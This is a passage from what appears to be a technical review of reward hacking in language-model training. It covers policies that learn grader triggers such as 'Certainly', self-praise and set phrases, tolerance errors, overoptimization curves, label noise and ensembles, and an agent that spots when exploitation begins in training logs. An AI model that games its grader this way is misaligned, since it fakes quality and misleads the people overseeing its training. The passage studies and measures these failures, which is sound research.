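The outcomes are also more extreme than simple reweighting predicts. If training only restricted the starting policy to responses that the grader accepts, the gold reward would end at roughly 0.8 with "let me verify" and 0.6 with "reason step by". It ended at 0.89 and 0.02, which suggests that the two behaviors compete until one nearly eliminates the other. This is consistent with how ordinary gradients tend to favour the more common of two equally rewarded responses. A fixed phrase may also have an advantage because it works on every problem, while the correct number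 is different each time.

These experiments provide little evidence about very rare triggers, since even the rarest phrase occurred in one response in twenty. The one exception is a test with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect. Credit for "Certainly" produced a lower plateau in this model than it did in the base model. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model already gave many correct answers without that opening, so the word had little connection with correctness.

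### Near misses and one-sided tolerances

The skills that help a policy answer correctly also help it earn undeserved rewards from a grader that accepts approximate answers. If the right answer is 1,043.92, a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything between about 940 and 1,148. By step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell within the accepted range. All four responses to a problem then usually received the same reward, so learning stopped. Widening the tolerance tenfold lowered final accuracy by only another 2 to 4 points, because even the narrower range was easy to hit.

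Egashira and colleagues then cut the range in half, so that the grader credited near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This grader makes fewer errors at the start of training because it credits only some of the wrong answers that the full-range grader did. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a policy's answers follow a bell curve around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 5%. If the grader accepts answers within 10% on either side of the right one, aiming at the right answer earns credit 95% of the time, and aiming 5% too high earns it 84% of the time. If the grader accepts only the upper half of that range, aiming at the right answer earns credit 48% of the time, and aiming 5% too high earns it 68% of the time. The one-sided grader therefore rewards the policy for overestimating.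 Real arithmetic mistakes do not follow a bell curve, but the incentive is in the direction that Egashira and colleagues propose.

The plateau under a symmetric tolerance is less stable than the main table suggests. In a run with Dr. GRPO, accuracy began to fall after about step 200 as more answers came close to the correct one without matching it. With the instruction-tuned model, training collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. The authors think this model could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not the collapse.

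### Consistent errors that did little harm

A systematic trigger can still be hard to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried a grader that credited wrong answers whose length fell within a certain interval. In most settings, the share of wrong answers credited stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Wide intervals did more damage, as did intervals around 300, close to the length at which clean training settles. It is apparently difficult for a policy to learn to produce answers of a particular length unless training is already moving it toward that length.

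The effect also depends on how reliably the grader makes the error. When the grader credited "python" only half the time, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as under a perfect grader. At 80%, the Qwen run began to collapse, started recovering after about step 100, and ended below the clean level. Gupta and Joshi attribute the harmless result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the gold reward of the starting policy's responses, so it is the same at 50% as at 100%.

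The average rewards offer a better explanation. A wrong response with the trigger receives 0.5 or 0.8 on average, while a policy that solves 90% of the problems receives at least 0.9. Solving the problems therefore earns more reward once the policy is accurate enough. When the trigger always works, a correct answer can't earn more than a wrong one with the trigger.

Errors that depend on the material being graded can do more or less harm than random errors of the same frequency. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied simulated robots that learn from a teacher's choice between two clips of behavior. At an error rate of 10%, errors tied to features of the clips usually did more harm than uniformly random ones, with a worse final result in 83% of comparisons, though the difference was often smaller than the spread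 over five runs. Some error patterns were consistently easier to learn from on particular tasks. For a simulated walker with 40% of choices reversed, the average return was 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they fell at random.

The clearest case uses a small vision-language model as the teacher for balancing a pole on a cart. The teacher chose the wrong clip 45.8% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The learner still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of choices was wrong at random and about −22 in the best runs. The teacher judged clearly different images well, and most of its mistakes were between nearly identical ones, where a wrong choice does little harm. The same teacher failed on a harder football task. These learners first fit a reward model to the choices and had no language to exploit, so the result applies to rubric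 training only by analogy. A grader with a high error rate may still be useful if it errs mainly between responses of similar quality.

### Mixing in a correct grader

If a correct grader is available but expensive, it can score some of the updates while the flawed grader scores the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that where the flawed grader alone made performance plateau, using the correct grader on every tenth update was enough to let performance keep improving, though with a delay. When the flawed grader gave credit for "python", the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct grader on every second update.

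In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which both graders reward. Once every response contains the trigger, the policy improves only through updates scored by the correct grader, which explains the delay.

Group-relative training may explain why a collapse needs more frequent correction. A policy that is right 0.6% of the time has a 2.4% chance of giving at least one right answer in a group of four. The correct grader would reject all four responses in nearly every group and so produce no update. A late switch to a better grader would probably fail, because correct grading has to begin while the policy still gives some right answers.

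The broad pattern is fairly robust for decimal sums, the only task in these runs. Three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model all gave the same qualitative outcomes. Most runs had a single flaw, and combining flaws made the outcome harder to predict. When the grader both credited "Certainly" and rejected English, with rejection taking priority, Qwen avoided the trigger by switching to Chinese, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same grader.

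### Adding a bias to a rubric grader

Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to plant such flaws in rubric training. One language model grades each response with the rubric, and its score serves as the gold reward. A second request to the same model asks only whether the response shows a chosen feature. The proxy reward is

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = R_{\text{gold}} + \alpha\,B,$$

where $B$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5, half the range of the gold score. This is a large bias: the false credit for the bicarbonate calculation described earlier was worth 0.13.

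The gold grader is itself a language model. Two authors regraded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average. This difference is small compared with the planted bonus, but it makes the gold reward less certain here than in arithmetic.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B graded it. One set of runs used VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks, and the other used HealthBench, which contains open-ended medical questions. On each dataset, the authors planted four biases, one per run:

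- **Lexical:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask".
- **Tone:** blessings or reassuring, polite closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

The policy exploited six of the eight combinations of bias and domain. The exceptions were the tone bias on instruction-following tasks and the format bias on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect these features are too rare in those domains for the policy to find during the run.

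They date the onset of exploitation to when the average gap between proxy and gold reward reaches 0.08 to 0.12 and the feature appears in 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring responses. They try twelve combinations of thresholds in these ranges and use the most frequent result. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap reaches its threshold only when about one response in five has the feature, so the onset marks when exploitation becomes visible, which is later than the first rewarded occurrence.

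| Prompts | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### Which biases the policy finds

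The odds ratio in the table measures how often the feature accompanies good answers during the first 60 steps. A response counts as good if its gold score exceeds 0.5 and as bad otherwise. With $n$ for the number of responses of each kind, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{n_{\text{good, with}}\;\, n_{\text{bad, without}}}{n_{\text{good, without}}\;\, n_{\text{bad, with}}},$$

where "with" and "without" refer to the biased feature.

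A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise in a good response are about half those in a bad one. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies discover a bias sooner when the trait it favors is associated with good answers, because they can adopt the trait without lowering quality.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of the usual 5% significance level. The repeated runs with other bonus sizes weaken the claim further. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias on instructions had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on health questions, yet its onset came almost 200 steps later. If the ratio covers only the first 30 steps, the same reversal appears at all three bonus sizes. The paper nonetheless reports that the relationship held throughout. Self-praise did have the lowest ratio and the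 latest onset on both datasets.

The size of the difference in onset does not fit the simple covariance model well either. If half of the responses without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 implies that about 35% of those with it succeed. If the average gold score differs by the same 0.15, the total advantage of self-praise is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for a feature unrelated to quality. The bias would then take about 1.4 times as long to spread under the model, but the observed onsets differ by a factor of seven.

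Starting frequency could produce a difference of that size. The earlier calculation for ordinary gradients gave a factor of eight between features that start at 1% and at 10%. The odds ratio doesn't measure how often a feature appears, and self-praise is plausibly much rarer at the start than a polite closing remark.

Egashira and colleagues' account is better supported because they consider frequency and quality together, and their phrase experiments keep frequency within a fairly narrow range. Wang and colleagues also rely on frequency to explain the two biases that the policy never exploited. Training on several biases with equal starting frequencies but different odds ratios would separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of frequency.

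The two graders also differ in whether a good response can gain from the error. In the arithmetic runs, a trigger adds nothing to a correct answer, which already has full credit. In CHERRL, the bonus is added to whatever the response has earned, so the policy gains most from responses that are good and also trigger the bias. A rubric grader that wrongly credits a criterion resembles the arithmetic case for that criterion, while a grader that scores from 1 to 10 and is lenient towards confident writing is closer to CHERRL.

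### How the size of the bonus matters

A larger bonus brings the onset forward but has little effect on how fast the feature spreads afterwards. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with different values of $\alpha$:

| Bonus | Health, lexical: onset | From 20% to 60% of responses | Instructions, format: onset | From 20% to 30% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 steps | 316 | 140 steps |
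| 0.5 | 91 | 18 steps | 301 | 140 steps |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 steps | 262 | 143 steps |

They attribute the slow spread of the format bias to the difficulty of producing the format. When they asked the untrained policy to produce each feature on purpose, it succeeded in 66% of 300 attempts with the format, 95% with self-praise, and nearly always with the lexical and tone features.

Difficulty explains the contrast between biases. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may explain why the bonus size hardly matters after onset. Early in training, differences in gold score account for most of the spread in rewards, so a larger bonus stands out more. Once the feature appears in many responses, the bonus itself creates much of the spread, so the division partly cancels out its size. If so, reducing a bias without removing it delays the feature's onset but does little to slow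 its later growth. The smallest bonus tested was 0.3, so the effect of the smaller biases likely in a rubric remains unmeasured.

### What the exploited biases cost

After training, the policies took benchmarks in the domain on which they had trained, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. The scores are as follows:

| Benchmark | Before training | No bias | Lexical | Self-praise | Format | Tone |
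|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 23.7 | 27.3 | |
| HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 | 36.1 | | 43.2 |

Every exploited bias lowered the score by 3.0 to 11.3 points compared with clean training. On instruction following, all three biased policies scored below the untrained model. On medical questions, the lexical and tone biases removed most of the benefit of training, but only self-praise made the policy worse than the untrained model.

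Self-praise caused the largest loss on both benchmarks and had the lowest odds ratios. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers associated with bad answers do the most damage once they spread. Self-praise was also the slowest bias to appear in these runs, and a run stopped at step 400 would have looked free of it.

The losses from the lexical bias on instructions and the tone bias on medical questions are harder to explain, because both features were about as common in good responses as in bad ones. Under the covariance model, a bonus that is independent of quality should not change quality. One possible reason for the losses is that the bonus increases the spread of rewards, which shrinks the normalised signal from the rubric. Another is that co-occurrence was measured in the first 60 steps, when the policy still used a word like "empower" in the ordinary way, and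 may not apply once the policy fills its answers with it.

General benchmarks were less sensitive. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the policy trained with self-praise on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the clean policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-praise also raised the scores given by the benchmark's grader.

All these figures come from one small policy and one grading model, so Gupta and Joshi list the study among results based on a single seed or a single policy-grader pair.

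### Finding the onset in training logs

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the gold reward or the bias in advance. Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model agent could tell when the exploitation began from an ordinary training log, which contains the step, prompt, rubric, response and total score. The agent can read samples, count phrases, run its own Python analysis and keep track of hypotheses. In its successful searches, it compared samples from distant points in the run, identified a suspicious pattern in the responses, and then narrowed down when that pattern began to spread.

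The version built on Qwen3.5-plus raised an alert in all six runs, and its estimates missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the format bias, which spread so gradually that its reference onset depended on the threshold used, and the estimate still fell within the resulting range. General-purpose coding agents also flagged every run, but their estimates were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. One of them used the same Qwen model, so the search procedure seems to account for part of the improvement.

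A simpler monitor read three responses, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed half of the runs, and showing it the proxy scores did not help. Shortcuts such as a friendly closing line look innocent in any single response and become suspicious only when their frequency changes.

The agent was better at identifying when the problem arose than what caused it. It described the tone bias as padding with commentary and the lexical bias on medical questions as growing length, although its evidence for the lexical bias included the phrase "feel free". Someone who used those labels to repair the grader might have corrected the wrong fault. All six test runs contained an exploited bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms during healthy training.

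## Curves of true quality during optimization against a learned grader

A learned grader has errors that nobody has listed, unlike a planted flaw, whose trigger is known. Researchers can still measure the combined effect of these errors by optimizing a policy against the grader for longer and longer and recording the gold reward along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed this method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later curves of this kind are based on their design.

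### A large model in place of people

The graders in these experiments are reward models, which learn to score responses from comparisons: pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Labels from people would have cost too much for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. The experiment has three steps:

1. A policy writes pairs of responses, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labels the one it scores higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
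2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. Each of them serves as a proxy.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters is optimized against one proxy, while the gold model scores the same responses without influencing the policy.

Gao and colleagues used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-$n$ selection. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ responses from it, and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

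One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest. The top proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy scored a definition of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment and can also give bad answers high scores. Because scores on a single prompt are this erratic, the curves average over many prompts.

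### The two fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The average gold reward then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the measurements and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in earlier sections. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

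Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}, \qquad d_{\text{zero}} = e^{\alpha/\beta} = e\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

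Take $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.3 as invented values. The reinforcement-learning curve then looks like this:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.27 |

The policy reaches 84% of the peak true reward at less than half the distance to the peak and a quarter of the peak's KL divergence. The proxy reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so it can't be used to detect when true quality starts to fall.

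The position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. A modest error in estimating $\beta$ therefore produces a large error in the predicted stopping point.

With the same two constants, the gain from best-of-$n$ would peak at $d$ = 1.67. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 43 samples. The gain would fall to zero at about 180,000 samples.

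Both formulas are empirical. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several others. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy graders gave higher peaks in true quality. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ fixed for all proxy sizes and explain the whole improvement by a smooth fall in $\beta$ as size increased. Under best-of-$n$, both constants changed with size.

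**Data.** Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, though the constants varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold reward unchanged, while using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

**Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion but gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost identical, so the larger policy did not exploit the grader more. These results cover only two policy sizes.

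In these runs, a KL penalty stopped the policy at a smaller distance but didn't change the gold reward at any given distance. It worked like early stopping, as in the simple model described earlier, where a stronger penalty is equivalent to a shorter run. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

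KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, because reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. When true quality is plotted against the proxy reward instead, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

The fitted law also suggests a benefit from retraining the grader on fresh outputs. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new grader for each stage and the same constants throughout. Adding up the stages gives

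$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

In the worked example, four stages would add 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4, or about 4.3, to a peak reward of 3.1. Gao and colleagues present this as an extrapolation and did not test it. The extrapolation must fail for very short stages, because the law fails near $d = 0$.

### Which errors bend the curve

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, and connect $\alpha$ with the regressional effect. The earlier selection formula implies that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never peaks and falls.

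They attribute the downturn, and so $\beta$, mainly to the extremal effect, since optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those the grader learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the grader may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

The effect of grader size fits this interpretation, since $\beta$ was the coefficient that fell with size and larger graders plausibly fail less on unfamiliar text. But the evidence is indirect. Gao and colleagues did not identify particular errors, and heavy-tailed independent errors could also break the rule that gold reward always rises. They expected no adversarial effect, because their GPT-3 policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

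### How mislabelled comparisons become fixed errors

Every label in these experiments agreed with the gold model, so true quality can peak without any random error. Human labels are less consistent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. This disagreement enters when the grader is trained, earlier than the similar-looking noise that policy training is supposed to tolerate.

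Suppose random errors reverse 25% of the labels. With unlimited data, this would do little harm, because most labels would still favour the better response in every kind of comparison. But in a finite dataset, a feature that truly improves responses might decide only five comparisons. There is about a 10% chance that three or more of those five labels are reversed, in which case the reward model would learn that the feature is bad. With 50 such comparisons, the chance that most of the labels are reversed is below one in a thousand.

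If a thousand features each decided only five comparisons, the reward model could learn about a hundred of them backwards. Random errors in the labels would then become systematic errors in the grader, because the trained reward model would apply each mistake to every new response with that feature.

A 25% flip rate therefore affects training differently here than in the earlier experiments with random flips. During policy training, new errors can cancel over many updates, so the flips mostly slow learning. Flips in a reward model's training data can change which responses the model scores highest.

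*AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, provides evidence for this. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained reward models on labels from three sources and optimized policies against them. They measured variability as the average disagreement between one annotation and the majority of three others. People then compared the responses of the PPO-trained policies with those of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003:

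| Source of the labels | Variability | Decline under optimization | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 | yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | no | 50% |

The starting policy won 44% of its comparisons. Training on the noisy simulated labels therefore did not improve the win rate, while training on the consistent GPT-4 labels raised it by 6 points. The single GPT-4 prompt was not simply a much better judge, since it agreed with human majorities 65% of the time, about as often as another person did.

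The comparison between the two simulated sources does not isolate random noise, because the 13 annotators also used different prompts and models and so had different preferences. Dubois and colleagues tested the components separately. The decline was strongest with both the varied annotators and the reversed labels, but it "also seems present" with the reversed labels alone, which is tentative support for the argument.

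The crowdworkers' labels were more than three times as variable as GPT-4's, yet they led to the best policy according to human judges. This is probably because the labels reflected what those judges wanted and because Dubois and colleagues chose a stopping point before the decline had undone the gains. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so the absence of a decline with GPT-4's labels does not show that consistency prevents it. The reward model in *AlpacaFarm* had 7 billion parameters, more than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, so quality may have peaked only with more optimization than the experiment applied.

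### What ensembles can correct

Coste and colleagues added label noise directly to the design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their main proxies 44 million. One set of proxies learned from clean labels and another from labels of which 25% were wrong. They trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

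- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

Under best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 samples, none of the three ensemble combinations overoptimized when the labels were clean, and only the mean did when they were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than that of single proxies with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

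The mean may have failed for two reasons. First, averaging five proxies would remove much of the error from label noise if their errors were independent, but these proxies probably shared some mistakes because they all learned from the same mislabelled comparisons. Second, averaging diluted the mistakes they did not share but left some reward for exploiting them. The disagreement among the proxies supports the second reason. When PPO optimized the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the proxies rose to about two and a half times its initial value, which suggests that the policy moved towards responses that some proxies overrated. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

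The decline in gold reward was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-$n$. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reduced the decline but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and the policy then ended with a clearly lower gold reward. This is expected if the penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also keep the policy from reaching the peak.

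None of these methods can detect a mistake that all five proxies share, because it creates no disagreement. A group of language model graders trained on similar data has the same limitation.

### The same curve without a separate grader

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in true quality with these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC. The gold reward was the models' win rate against reference summaries, as judged by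 GPT-4.

With weak KL constraints, some runs reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which sets a fixed target for the margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a curve with a single peak but are not enough to choose between these last two formulas.

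Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparison data leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy treats these two responses alike. The policy can give each a probability of 50%, or put nearly all probability on the third response, which no annotator saw. Random labelling errors produce such contradictions, but the data don't fully determine the probabilities of unseen responses even when every label is right.

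Every policy trained this way implies a reward for each response, and Rafailov and colleagues checked how often this reward ranked pairs correctly. Among models of one size, they found no discernible relation between that accuracy and the win rate, so accuracy did not reveal which policies had gone wrong. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that separate reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimization. The two results test different things, because a separate reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas the reward implied by a DPO policy changes with it.

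### How far a given amount of data can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

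The formula comes from a simple model in which each response has a normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the others. The best of $m$ such responses lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data cap the gain at about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Separately, a policy within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller of the two limits applies. (The full theorem also includes the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.)

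The formula implies sharply diminishing returns from additional comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7 units.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and recorded the highest gold reward under best-of-$n$ selection. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a linear fit of this reward against $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation. This was practically the same as the 99.0% for $\log M$, but higher than the 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies.

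The curves kept their general shape when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels once, with 33.6% differing from the clean labels, and kept them fixed. The fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. In their theory, noise lowers the guaranteed gain but does not change how it grows, because additional comparisons average the noise out. This averaging requires collecting more data, so the mistakes remain in a fixed dataset.

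Their noise was also milder than its rate suggests, because the chance of a wrong label was close to one half when two responses were nearly equal in quality and small when one was clearly better. Coste and colleagues reversed labels regardless of the difference in quality, which put more wrong labels on pairs where the mistake matters.

The theory predicts that gold reward plateaus and never declines. Its proof defines a response's proxy score as the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing this score cannot lower the gold reward, because the two are equal on average for any policy. By this argument, overoptimization requires a grader that gives high scores to responses about which its data provide little information. An uncertainty penalty like that of Coste and colleagues moves these scores in the right direction. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses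 from a fixed policy, so their results do not show whether the law holds when training changes the policy itself.

### Curves under rubric rewards

A language model grading with a rubric differs from these reward models because explicit criteria limit what can earn credit. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether gold reward still peaks and then falls with such a grader. The paper begins by calculating which grading errors matter most.

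Rank a prompt's responses by true quality from 0 to 1, and let the grader rearrange that ranking. With a KL coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy weights a response with proxy rank $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$. How far it moves from the starting policy depends only on $\beta$, while its quality depends on which responses the grader has placed near the top. The table applies their formula to three graders. The win rate is the chance that a response beats one from the starting policy:

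| Grader's ranking | KL divergence 1.3 | KL divergence 3.6 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Best 10% of responses in reverse order | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Worst 90% of responses in reverse order | 64% | 99% | 100% |

A grader that misorders nine tenths of all responses leads to an almost perfect policy if it ranks the best tenth correctly. A grader that misorders only the best tenth looks better at first, but its policy's win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls to 90%. Zhang and colleagues describe the win rate as collapsing when the grader misorders the best responses, but the size of the fall depends on how many it misorders. Reversing the order of the best half would return the win rate to 50%, where it started.

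The exponential weight depends on the rank the proxy grader gives a response, so errors in grading poor responses are harmless only if the grader still ranks those responses low. A grader that gives credit to any answer containing "Certainly" can rank bad answers at the very top.

In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini graded with it, and GRPO trained Qwen3-8B-Base. To sharpen a rubric at the top, GPT-4.1 received two strong responses and added criteria that told them apart. In one medical case, two responses had tied until it added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows win rates on medical prompts against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and scores on HealthBench. The last two columns show how often the rubric reward agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two responses was better:

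| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

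Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% does not mean that the rubrics ranked strong responses backwards. The results mostly support the emphasis on the top of the scale, except that the last rubric agreed slightly less often on strong responses than the one above it but produced the better policy.

In longer runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came only late in training. Explicit criteria therefore delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues plot these curves against training steps rather than KL divergence and fit no formula to them, so the curves cannot be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues.

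The decline also has more than one possible cause. The gold reward here is GPT-4.1's overall preference, so it falls when the grader misjudges a criterion or when the policy neglects something the rubric leaves out. All runs used the same grader and differed only in their rubrics, so the delay shows that the rubrics' content mattered. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so it may have overlooked the same faults in both roles. HealthBench is a partly independent check because its criteria come from experts.

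Rubric training can also turn a random error into a fixed one, as reward models do with mislabelled comparisons. A language model samples each prompt's rubric once and may leave out a criterion that another sample would have included. The grader then scores every response to that prompt without the criterion, on every pass through the data. Such omissions should partly cancel across the training set if they vary from prompt to prompt, but if the rubric-writing model regularly omits the same kind of requirement, the policy can learn to ignore it everywhere.

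## How grader accuracy changes as the policy's outputs change

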